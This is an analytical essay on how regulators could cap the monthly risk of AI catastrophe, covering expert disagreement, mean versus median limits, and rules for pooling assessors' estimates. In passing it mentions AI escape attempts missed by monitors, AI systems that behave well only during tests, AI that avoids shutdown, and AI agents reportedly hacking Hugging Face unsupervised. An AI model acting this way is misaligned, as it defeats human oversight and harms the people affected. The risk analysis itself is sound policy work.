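Estimates as far apart as these two groups' may still fall on the same side of a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that all of the risk by 2100 falls within the AI Futures Project's 54 company-months (three companies over 18 months). The concerned group's 20% then works out to 0.41% per company-month, and the skeptics' 0.12% to 0.002%. Both are below a cap of 1% per company-month, though they differ by more than a hundredfold. If the cap were 0.1%, only the skeptics' estimate would be below it.

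However, an estimate for the century accounts for the chance that no such transition happens. If a concerned assessor thinks the chance of the transition is 40%, and her 20% estimate of catastrophe comes entirely from it, her estimate rises to 50% once the transition begins. That is 1.3% per company-month, which exceeds the cap. Assessors should therefore estimate the risk for the coming month from what the companies are doing, and nobody should convert an old survey answer into a monthly figure.

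A 1% cap would look very loose by the 2026 panel's estimates. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which averages roughly 0.02% a month for all companies together. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10% over the next decade, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report from September 2026. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is still only 0.09% a month. The AI Futures Project's assumptions imply 2.6% a month for each company at full speed. Some of this difference comes from how harm is defined, but a government could make the same cap irrelevant or prohibitive by choosing different assessors.

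### Chemical plants and the Space Shuttle

Engineers who work with accident records and well-understood physics can also disagree widely. In European benchmark exercises, separate teams analyzed the same ammonia installation, with eleven teams in the first exercise, around 1990, and seven in a later one, the ASSURANCE project. Their frequency estimates for some accidents, such as a particular pipe breaking, differed by orders of magnitude. The ASSURANCE teams agreed more about which accidents would be the worst.

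Estimates for the Space Shuttle varied even more. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

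The shuttle flew 135 missions, two of which lost the vehicle and crew. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Estimates can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand even when the question is meaningful and one estimate is better than the other. But it took two fatal accidents to settle this disagreement, and an AI regulator cannot wait for a record of that kind. Even before Challenger, the shuttle engineers could also base their estimate on the many earlier rockets that had failed.

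### Whether governments should use such estimates

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages for AI doom are "absolutely unscientific". Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the case in detail, object to governments using such forecasts to restrict people, because a government owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

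Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could justify a probability with similar past cases or a reliable theory, but that AI extinction has neither. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating the effects of a big one, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. Forecasters are left with their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record shows that this judgment is reliable.

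Their reason is that ordinary scoring hardly penalizes someone who exaggerates small risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Both are scored by the logarithmic rule, a common method that uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster scores better.

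That calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all about events likelier than 1%. A regulator could design a far better test. If both answer the same questions, and all the events have true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is about 0.0025 points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of questions needed is then

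(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

This number of questions is large but feasible, so a regulator could detect assessors who habitually exaggerate risks of around 1%. The objection about similar cases is harder to answer, because the test questions would have to be about things like cyberattacks and laboratory accidents, not AI takeovers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both biases are plausible, but they do not show how large the error is. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

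A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it, as they claim. The reply has a more general form in decision theory. Suppose that a month's delay costs society an amount *B*, and that allowing the month's training adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe costing *L*. On expected cost alone, allowing it makes sense only if

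*p* < *B*/*L*.

If a delay costs $10 billion and a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile when the risk it prevents is above 0.1%. Even a regulator who declines to name a probability acts as if the risk were below 0.1% by allowing the training, or above 0.1% by forbidding it.

This reply seems correct, but it does not show that a numerical cap would work. A regulator's decision implies an assumption about whether the risk is above or below the cap, but it gives no reason to think the assumption is accurate. Sometimes a precise estimate is not needed. One skeptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

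Such measures can't settle whether a particular training run may continue, because the regulator has to say yes or no. If one assessor estimates 0.3%, another estimates 3%, and nobody can tell who is right, the run may continue under Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof but must stop under a safety case, which puts the burden on the developer. That dispute is about who should bear the consequences when the risk is unknown, so better forecasting would not resolve it.

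Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against putting a survey average into law. It is weaker against a monthly estimate for one company, because assessors with inside access could base parts of it on tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a relevant record. But assessors making the monthly estimate would still have to infer from what the system can do whether it would cause a catastrophe, and the objection applies in full to that inference.

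Some estimates may also be low because forecasters expect regulation. A reader of Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or curb dangerous AI. If an assessor reports 0.3% because she assumes the regulator will intervene, the regulator can't use that figure as a reason not to intervene. The question put to assessors would have to specify that the company carries on as planned. Kestin and Soares similarly told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

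### Which disagreements evidence could reduce

A regulator can reduce some of the spread in estimates before anyone does more research by asking every assessor to consider the same harm over the same period, with the same assumptions about regulation. A company can then test some of the remaining disagreements. In the earlier example, one assessor thought monitoring would miss 5% of escape attempts and the other thought it would miss 50%. If the company staged 20 attempts, the first would expect the monitors to miss about one and the second about ten. The result would probably show who was closer, if both had agreed beforehand that staged attempts resemble real ones.

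Evidence about the speed of AI progress should also help. The 2026 panel's median estimate for 2050 or 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so two experts could differ fivefold just because they expect different speeds. By 2030, they will know which expected speed was closer to the actual one.

Dramatic demonstrations may persuade the skeptics more than further argument would. In the 2023 project, they said that real examples of dangerous capabilities would influence their views. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, acting without human supervision, hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The institute had closed its survey a month before the attack, so its figures do not show whether the attack changed anyone's estimate.

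Most of the gap may still last for years. One of the best questions the 2023 participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned participants were waiting to see how research on controlling AI turned out, while the skeptics were watching for lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because trusted peers changing their minds would suggest that important new information had appeared, though some participants may simply defer to their peers.

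## Whether the limit applies to the mean, the median or a high percentile

Even a regulator with only one assessor has to decide what to compare with the limit, because the assessor will be uncertain about the rate of catastrophe. Her best guess might be 0.5% a month, though 5% would not shock her. Whether the company complies with a limit of 1% then depends on whether the regulator uses the mean, the median or a high percentile of her probability distribution for the rate.

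Earthquake engineers face the same choice. Many of their studies publish the mean, the median and several percentiles of the estimated hazard, according to Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*. Adams, Halchuk and Weichert, in *Lower Probability Hazard, Better Performance?*, describe maps for Canada's building code that give median values, but *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that the mean is always preferable when a decision needs a single number.

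### One assessor with a lognormal estimate

A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe uncertainty about a rate that could be several times higher or lower than the best guess. The logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, so the assessor thinks the rate is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. Her uncertain rate can be written as

rate = median × exp(σ*Z*),

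where *Z* follows the standard bell curve and σ measures how uncertain she is.

To find the mean, average exp(σ*Z*) over the bell curve, whose height at *z* is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2). The two exponents combine as

σ*z* − *z*²/2 = σ²/2 − (*z* − σ)²/2.

The last term describes the same bell curve moved to the right by σ. Its area is still 1, so only the factor exp(σ²/2) remains:

mean / median = exp(σ²/2).

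The 95th percentile of *Z* is 1.645, so the 95th percentile of the rate is the median × exp(1.645σ). The error factor is the ratio of that percentile to the median, which gives

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645.

Suppose the median is 0.5% a month and the error factor is 10. Then σ is 1.40, the mean is 0.5% × exp(0.98), or about 1.3%, and the 95th percentile is 5%. The true rate exceeds the 1% limit if *Z* is above ln(2)/1.40, or 0.495, which has a probability of about 31%. The assessor therefore thinks the true rate is probably below the limit, but her probability of a catastrophe this month is the mean, which is above it. The company passes if the limit applies to the median and fails if it applies to the mean or the 95th percentile.

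The next table keeps the median at 0.5% and changes only the error factor.

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.55% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.62% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.81% | 2.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 5% | 31% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10% | 35% |

The 95th percentile reaches the limit at an error factor of 2, the mean reaches it at about 7, and the median never reaches it. When the error factor rises from 10 to 20, the chance that the rate exceeds 1% hardly changes, but the mean doubles because it also depends on how far above 1% the rate might be.

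With an error factor of 10, a 1% limit allows a median of up to 1% if it applies to the median, 0.38% if it applies to the mean, and 0.1% if it applies to the 95th percentile. A government could therefore make its rule ten times stricter or looser for this assessor by switching between the median and the 95th percentile, without changing the published limit.

The mean falls at different percentiles in different distributions. For a lognormal distribution, it lies at the 63rd percentile when the error factor is 3 and the 76th when the error factor is 10. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, an analysis of US earthquake hazard, warns that when outliers dominate, a value close to the mean can lie far from the 50th percentile.

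### The argument for the mean

The case for the mean is strongest when a regulator is deciding about a single exposure, such as one month of training. It assumes that what matters to the people exposed is whether the catastrophe happens. If the month passes safely, a 3% rate has done them no more harm than a 0.1% rate.

The next premise is that the assessor can express her doubt about the rate as probabilities. She might give equal chances to 0.1% and 3%. It also seems hard to deny that if she learned the rate was 3%, she should give this month's catastrophe a probability of 3%. The law of total probability then combines her doubt about the rate with the chance variation that would remain if she knew it:

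P(catastrophe) = sum over all rates *r* of P(the rate is *r*) × *r*.

The right-hand side is the mean of the rate, which is 1.55% here. Some philosophers of probability, including Bruno de Finetti, hold that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge, so separating the rate from the uncertainty about it is only a convenience.

The final premise is that the decision should depend only on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Suppose one company draws a ball from a barrel of 10,000, of which 155 are marked, and drawing a marked ball means catastrophe. A second company tosses a coin to choose between two barrels of the same size, one with 10 marked balls and one with 300, and then draws a ball. Both companies have a 1.55% chance of drawing a marked ball, so a regulator who allowed only one of them to draw would need a reason other than the danger.

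If all four premises are true, only the mean of her estimate should count for one exposure. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* adds that the mean fits how safety goals and cost-benefit analysis already work. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the loss by the probability of suffering it, and that probability is the mean.

Mean risks can also be added together, at least when they are small, whereas medians cannot. Suppose a system has two unrelated possible defects. Each has a 40% chance of being real, and a real defect adds a 2% risk of catastrophe this month. Each defect has a median risk of zero and a mean risk of 0.8%. But there is a 64% chance that at least one is real, so the median risk for the whole system is 2%. Under a median limit of 1%, a company could get each defect approved on its own, even though the whole system exceeds the limit. Under a mean limit of 1%, the regulator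 could add the two means and see that the total, 1.6%, was too high.

### Objections to the mean

The mean depends heavily on the upper tail of the distribution, which is the part the assessor knows least about. In the example with an error factor of 10, rates above 5% a month have only a 5% chance of being true, but they contribute about 40% of the mean. Without that contribution, the mean falls from 1.3% to 0.8% and the company passes. The lognormal curve can also mislead because it includes impossible values. At an error factor of 30, nearly a third of the mean comes from monthly probabilities above 100%.

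But catastrophe is most likely in those cases, so a statistic that leaves them out omits much of the danger. The tail should also correspond to something specific, such as the possibility that an AI system recognizes tests and behaves well only during them. If the company shows that this isn't happening, and so rules out every rate above 5%, the assessor's mean falls from 1.3% to about 0.84% and the company gets permission. Her median falls only from 0.50% to 0.46%. Work on the worst possibilities therefore helps a company meet a limit on the mean but barely helps it meet one on the median. The assessor still has to justify the tail of her distribution, though, and should replace the lognormal curve where it gives impossible values.

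A limit on the mean can also penalize assessors for being candid about uncertainty. If two assessors have the same median, the one who admits to more uncertainty will typically report a higher mean, so a company has a reason to prefer an overconfident assessor. Douglas and colleagues point out that the spread of published results in earthquake studies represents the uncertainty a study captured, so a study that included too few possibilities may look precise. A limit on the median avoids this penalty only because the median doesn't depend on how uncertain the assessor is.

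Other critics disagree that a regulator should treat the two barrel companies alike. Many people are averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer a known risk to an unknown one. In a thought experiment published in 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of drawing black is consistent with both choices. A regulator with the same attitude would be stricter about a rate that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.7% than about a known rate of 0.9%, although both have a mean of 0.9%.

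For the month itself, the extra strictness has no clear benefit, since the chance of catastrophe is the same. Aversion to ambiguity doesn't clearly favor stopping the company either. If the risks of delay are also poorly known, because a less careful rival might take the lead, a regulator who dislikes unknown risks has a reason to avoid both options. A society that wants more caution could instead lower the limit on the mean.

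The regulator still has a good reason to treat the two companies differently. A test might reveal whether the uncertain rate is 0.1% or 1.7%, while no test can improve on a rate that is already known. If the test is cheap, the regulator should order it before deciding, because the information is valuable even to a regulator who doesn't dislike ambiguity. A regulator should therefore look at the whole distribution when deciding what to investigate, even if only the mean determines the verdict.

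The objection from imprecise probabilities is that the assessor has no single distribution to average. The economist Frank Knight distinguished between probabilities that people can calculate, as with dice, or measure from records, and estimates that have neither basis. On this view, an assessor of AI risk might find several distributions equally reasonable. This differs from having one wide distribution, which still has a definite mean. Suppose she accepts any median from 0.2% to 1%, with an error factor of 10. Her mean then ranges from 0.5% to 2.7%, and she has no basis for choosing one value in that range.

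This may well describe assessors' state of mind better than a single curve does. It doesn't favor the median, though, because the median would also be a range. The law of total probability still applies to each accepted distribution, so the regulator ends up with a range of means, and the rule would have to specify which end counts. Using the upper end puts the burden on the company, but an assessor could then block almost anything by accepting one more pessimistic distribution. Using the lower end would let almost anything through, because accepting one optimistic distribution would be enough.

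The best argument for a high percentile is accountability. People who bear a risk that others have created may want more than an acceptable average. If the mean is exactly 1% and the error factor is 10, there is a 24% chance that the true rate is above 1%, so an official could not honestly tell the public she was confident that the company was within the limit. If the limit applied to the 95th percentile, she could say there was at most a 5% chance that the true rate was above the limit.

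A limit on the 95th percentile ignores how bad the remaining 5% might be. Suppose an assessor gives a 96% chance that a system is harmless and a 4% chance that it has a 50% risk of causing a catastrophe this month. The median and the 95th percentile are both zero, but the mean is 2%. If the limit were below 2%, the company would meet it at the 95th percentile but not at the mean. The people exposed would surely care about that 2% risk.

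The accountability objection still has some force because a mean limit can discourage testing. A company whose rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.7% passes a mean limit of 1%. It has no reason to run a decisive test, since a good result would bring no further permission and a bad one would lose it the permission it has. Under a limit on the 95th percentile, the same company fails unless a test shows that its rate is 0.1%. An assessor can't expect honest research to lower her mean, because the average of her possible later estimates equals her present one, but she can expect it to narrow the range. If the regulator can't order tests directly, a percentile limit is one way to get companies to pay for them.

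### Repeated exposure and shared error

The argument so far concerns a single month. Over a longer period, an assessor who is unsure of the monthly rate has to average the cumulative risks at each possible rate, as in the earlier example with 0.3% and 3%. Suppose the regulator permits 24 months, and she thinks monthly rates of 0.1% and 3% are equally likely. The cumulative risk is 2.4% at the lower rate and 52% at the higher one, so her overall probability is 27%. Calculating the cumulative risk from the average rate of 1.55% would give 31%, which is too high.

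The average rate gives too high an answer because a catastrophe that ends the activity can happen only once. In the dangerous case, many of the later months' risks are redundant, since the catastrophe may already have happened. For small risks, the difference can be found by expanding the formula:

1 − exp(−*rt*) ≈ *rt* − *r*²*t*²/2.

The average of *r*² exceeds the square of the average *r* by the variance of *r*. The average rate therefore overstates the cumulative risk by roughly

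variance of *r* × *t*² / 2.

In this example, using the average rate overstates the probability for one month by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The overstatement grows with the square of the time, at least at first. For six months, the average rate gives 8.9%, while the correct figure is 8.5%.

As safe months accumulate, the assessor's estimate for the next month falls from 1.55% to 1.30% after a year and 1.06% after two. After about 28 months it would drop below 1%, even if nobody had tested the system or made it safer. The lower estimate is legitimate evidence about the company's rate, but the regulator would have had to permit more than two years above the limit to obtain it.

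So the mean remains the right statistic over longer periods, though it doesn't show how different the two cases are. If the rate is 3%, the real risk is nearly twice the 27% figure.

For harms that society would survive, uncertainty about the rate also makes several events more likely, even though it makes it less likely that there will be any event at all. Suppose each event kills 1,000 people and another could follow. The expected number of events in 24 months is 0.37 whether the rate is known to be 1.55% a month or is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. But the chance of two or more events is about 5% with the known rate and 8% with the uncertain one.

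The same reasoning applies when the regulator oversees several companies. AI companies may use similar training methods, and assessors may rely on the same argument that monitoring works. If that argument is wrong about one company, it is probably wrong about the others. Suppose three companies each have an even chance of a 0.1% or 3% monthly rate. The chance that all three have the high rate is 50% if the same unknown fact determines every rate, but 12.5% if the rates are independent.

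Over 24 months, the probability that at least one of the three companies causes a catastrophe is 48% with shared error and 61% with independent errors. Calculating from the average rate instead gives 67%. Shared error lowers the overall probability because it concentrates the risk in cases where one catastrophe was already likely. In those cases the total risk is 88%, so approving more companies does not protect a regulator that has accepted a bad argument.

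When error is shared, news about one company is also evidence about the others. If one company has a near miss that is ten times as likely under the high rate as under the low one, the assessor's probability of the high rate rises from 50% to 91%. If the error is fully shared, her mean rises from 1.55% to 2.7% a month for all three companies, including the two that had no near miss.

### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI risk

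*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, applied standard methods for handling uncertainty to forecasts of an AI catastrophe and led to a dispute over which average to use. It won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for essays that might change the views of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

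Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that breaks a catastrophe into six steps, each of which must happen for the next to matter. For example, respondents gave an average probability of 72.8% that safe systems would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 57.0% that an AI system with enough opportunity would permanently disempower humanity. Multiplying the averages for all six steps gives 18.7%.

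He then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. A single low answer could bring the product close to zero, and no high answer could make up for it, because even an answer of 100% would leave the product unchanged. About half the forecasts were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates gave 1.6% as the headline figure but said the distribution was more important.

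The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability gives this mean. For an assessor who gives equal chances to 0.1% and 3%, it is 0.55%, which is below a 1% limit, but her actual probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 1.55%.

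In the discussion under Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Bates's headline should have been the ordinary mean of the simulated probabilities, 9.7%. He is right if the simulation describes one person's uncertainty about the true risk. The 5% of cases with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%. The geometric mean and the median are both below a limit of 5%, but the mean is above it.

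Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the apparent absence of alien civilizations. If there is an even chance of 10 billion civilizations or none, the expected number is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising. Ted Sanders, another contestant, thought this reasoning worked for aliens because the expected number of civilizations and the probability that there are none are different quantities. In the AI case, the quantity being averaged is already a probability. He objected that factoring it into further probabilities and taking a geometric mean produced a lower number without any new information. He softened the criticism after rereading the essay and seeing that Bates was combining survey answers.

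Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds by arguing that it has performed best at combining forecasts of complex events. Pooling several people's estimates is a different task from calculating one person's probability when she is unsure of the rate. Sevilla thought Bates's main error was treating the six steps as independent.

Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps a 20% chance and another gives each step 90%. Their overall estimates are 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average for each step is 55%, and the mean of the products is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. Mixing the answers cuts the mean by a factor of nearly ten because it assumes that someone who is wrong about one step is no more likely to be wrong about the next.

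Bates's respondents fit his assumption better than these two, but not entirely. When he multiplied each person's own six answers, the mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. He considered the difference modest for a question whose answer is uncertain by an order of magnitude or more. But it would matter to a regulator with a 10% limit, because the mean moves from just below the limit to well above it.

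The geometric mean was also sensitive to outliers, in this case low ones. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each step. Switching from the ordinary mean to a geometric mean to limit the influence of a few high values can therefore give a few low values too much influence.

The simulation therefore explains less of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% than it seems to. Bates had averaged the answers for each step using the geometric mean of odds, which gave extra weight to answers near 100%. With ordinary averages, the six steps multiply to about 9.7%. The simulation picked each step's answer independently, so its mean had to be about the same. The rest of the drop, from 9.7% to 1.6%, came from using a statistic other than the mean.

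## How a panel's estimates are combined into one verdict

Suppose a regulator asks five assessors for the probability that a company will cause a catastrophe this month. They answer 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 2% and 3%. Each figure is a mean, so it accounts for that assessor's doubt about the rate. The regulator needs a pooling rule, a formula that turns the five probabilities into one that can be compared with the 1% limit. The table compares four common rules and shows what happens if one assessor leaves.

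| Pooling rule | All five assessors | Without the 3% assessor | Without the 0.3% assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.32% (fail) | 0.90% (pass) | 1.58% (fail) |
| Median | 0.8% (pass) | 0.65% (pass) | 1.4% (fail) |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.94% (pass) | 0.70% (pass) | 1.25% (fail) |
| Maximum | 3% (fail) | 2% (fail) | 3% (fail) |

### Averaging the probabilities

A linear pool multiplies each assessor's probability by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. The arithmetic mean is the simplest linear pool, and the AI Futures Project's weighted average is another.

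The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a situation in which averaging the probabilities is clearly right. One of the five assessors has the correct probability, the other four add nothing useful, and the regulator has no idea which one to trust. Each assessor then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the law of total probability gives a risk of 1.32%. The assessor who estimated 3% contributes 0.6 points of that, nearly half. Her large share is appropriate because, if she is right, the risk is three times the limit.

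Averaging gives a bad estimate when there is good reason to think an outlier is mistaken. In a counterexample from the comments on the essay, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look worth buying.

A reply describes a case with the same numbers in which the opposite conclusion is correct. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both cases right, so a regulator has to ask the outlier for her reasons.

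### Averaging the strength of the evidence

The logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, with a weight for each assessor. For a pooled probability *p*, individual probabilities *p*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢ,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = sum over all assessors of *w*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)).

With equal weights, the pool gives 0.94% for the panel. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the pool by supposing that the assessors start from the same probability and that each one's evidence raises or lowers the log-odds by some amount. The pooled estimate is then what an imaginary assessor would conclude from the same starting probability if their evidence changed the log-odds by the average amount.

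An average is reasonable if all five assessors have read the same safety case. If they have found separate evidence, the regulator should add up the strength of that evidence. Suppose two assessors start at 3%, run unrelated tests, and each come down to 1.5%. Every rule in the table gives 1.5%, and the company fails. But each test roughly halved the odds, so together they cut the odds to about a quarter, and the right answer is 0.74%. The full Bayesian calculation must account for how the assessors' opinions depend on each other. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes this as difficult in practice and computationally intractable in general.

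As in Bates's survey, low estimates can have too much influence. If four assessors said 2%, a fifth assessor could make the company pass by saying 0.06%.

The result of geometric pooling can also depend on how the regulator divides up the harm. Suppose two assessors agree on a total risk of 2% from two mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe. One assigns 1.9% to the first route and 0.1% to the second, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their totals gives 2%, so the company fails. Pooling each route separately gives 0.44% for each, or 0.88% in total, so the company passes. Linear pooling gives 2% either way.

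The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If the assessors agree on how strongly a new test result counts, they get the same pooled estimate whether they update before or after pooling, whereas with a linear pool the order matters. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can have external Bayesianity and also give consistent totals. Some statisticians reply that a pooled figure need not behave like a belief, because nobody holds it.

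The linear pool gives a different result depending on whether the assessors pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. For a limit near 1%, this is a smaller problem than the logarithmic pool's inconsistency, which would let a company lower its pooled risk by proposing a longer list of routes to catastrophe. Suppose the five assessors see a reassuring test result that is half as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. With the linear pool, pooling before they update gives 0.664%, and pooling afterwards gives 0.667%. For an alarming result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, the figures are 11.8% and 11.1%, so the company fails either way.

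### Taking the middle or highest estimate

With five assessors, a limit on the median is a majority vote, so the company passes if at least three of them put the risk below 1%. Raising the highest estimate from 3% to 30% would leave the median at 0.8%. This protects the company from an assessor who is careless or determined to stop it, but an assessor who has found a fatal flaw also can't affect the verdict unless she persuades others.

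Taking the highest estimate gives every assessor a veto. This helps when one assessor has found a real flaw that the others missed. But the rule becomes stricter as the panel grows, even if nobody becomes more worried. Suppose a company's risk is well below the limit, and each assessor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly estimating that it is above. A panel of five would stop the company 41% of the time and a panel of twenty 88% of the time, so the company would want as few assessors as possible.

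### Which rule forecasts better

The geometric mean of odds tends to be more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median in tests on real forecasts. It beat both in a 2014 comparison by Satopää and colleagues, which used 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the arithmetic mean's error to 0.122, a larger improvement than switching to the geometric mean of odds.

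A regulator can't safely apply this result to a catastrophe limit. Forecasters could check the questions behind it within a few years, and most of those questions were not about events with a 1% chance. When probabilities are low, the geometric mean of odds also gives lower answers than the arithmetic mean, so it scores better when forecasters overestimate how often dramatic events happen. This advantage depends on a bias that assessors of AI risk may not share.

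Testing which rule is better for this purpose would also take thousands of questions. Suppose the arithmetic mean gives 1.32% on each question, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.94%, and the arithmetic mean is exactly right. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 8,800 such questions to have a 95% chance that the arithmetic mean would score better.

In theory, the best pooling rule depends on how forecasts are scored. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites a proof by Neyman and Roughgarden that, for each proper scoring rule, a particular pooling rule guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert chosen at random. That pooling rule is the arithmetic mean for squared error and the geometric mean of odds for the logarithmic score. The arithmetic mean still seems the better default for a regulator whose expected losses are proportional to the probability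 of catastrophe, provided that someone examines the outliers.

Some forecasters also "extremize" the pooled estimate by raising its odds to a power such as 1.5, because people who each hold part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. For the five assessors, a power of 1.5 would lower the pooled estimate from 0.94% to 0.09%. The adjustment pushes every estimate away from 50%, which makes little sense for an event that nobody thought had a probability near 50%.

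### Weighting assessors by their record

Equal weights assume that the regulator can't tell good assessors from bad ones. Cooke's classical model, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst writes these calibration questions, preferably at least 15, from the experts' field and chooses ones to which the experts don't know the answers (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. In an example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts in a food poisoning study estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

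An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst measures how far the actual shares are from these with

*T* = 2*N* × sum over the four ranges of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*),

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell in a range and *p* is the share that should have. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

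With ten questions, an expert scores 0.83 if one correct answer falls in each of her two outer ranges and four fall in each of her two inner ones. She scores about 0.002 if three fall in each outer range, which puts six of the ten outside her 90% intervals.

An expert's information score is higher when her intervals are narrower, so she can't earn a high weight by making them uselessly wide. Her weight is proportional to the product of her calibration and information scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the calibration questions, then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions, called a linear pool.

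Many experts do badly on these tests. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05, and Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues also randomly shuffled experts' answers within each panel and found that chance could not produce the observed differences in performance, so some experts are better than others.

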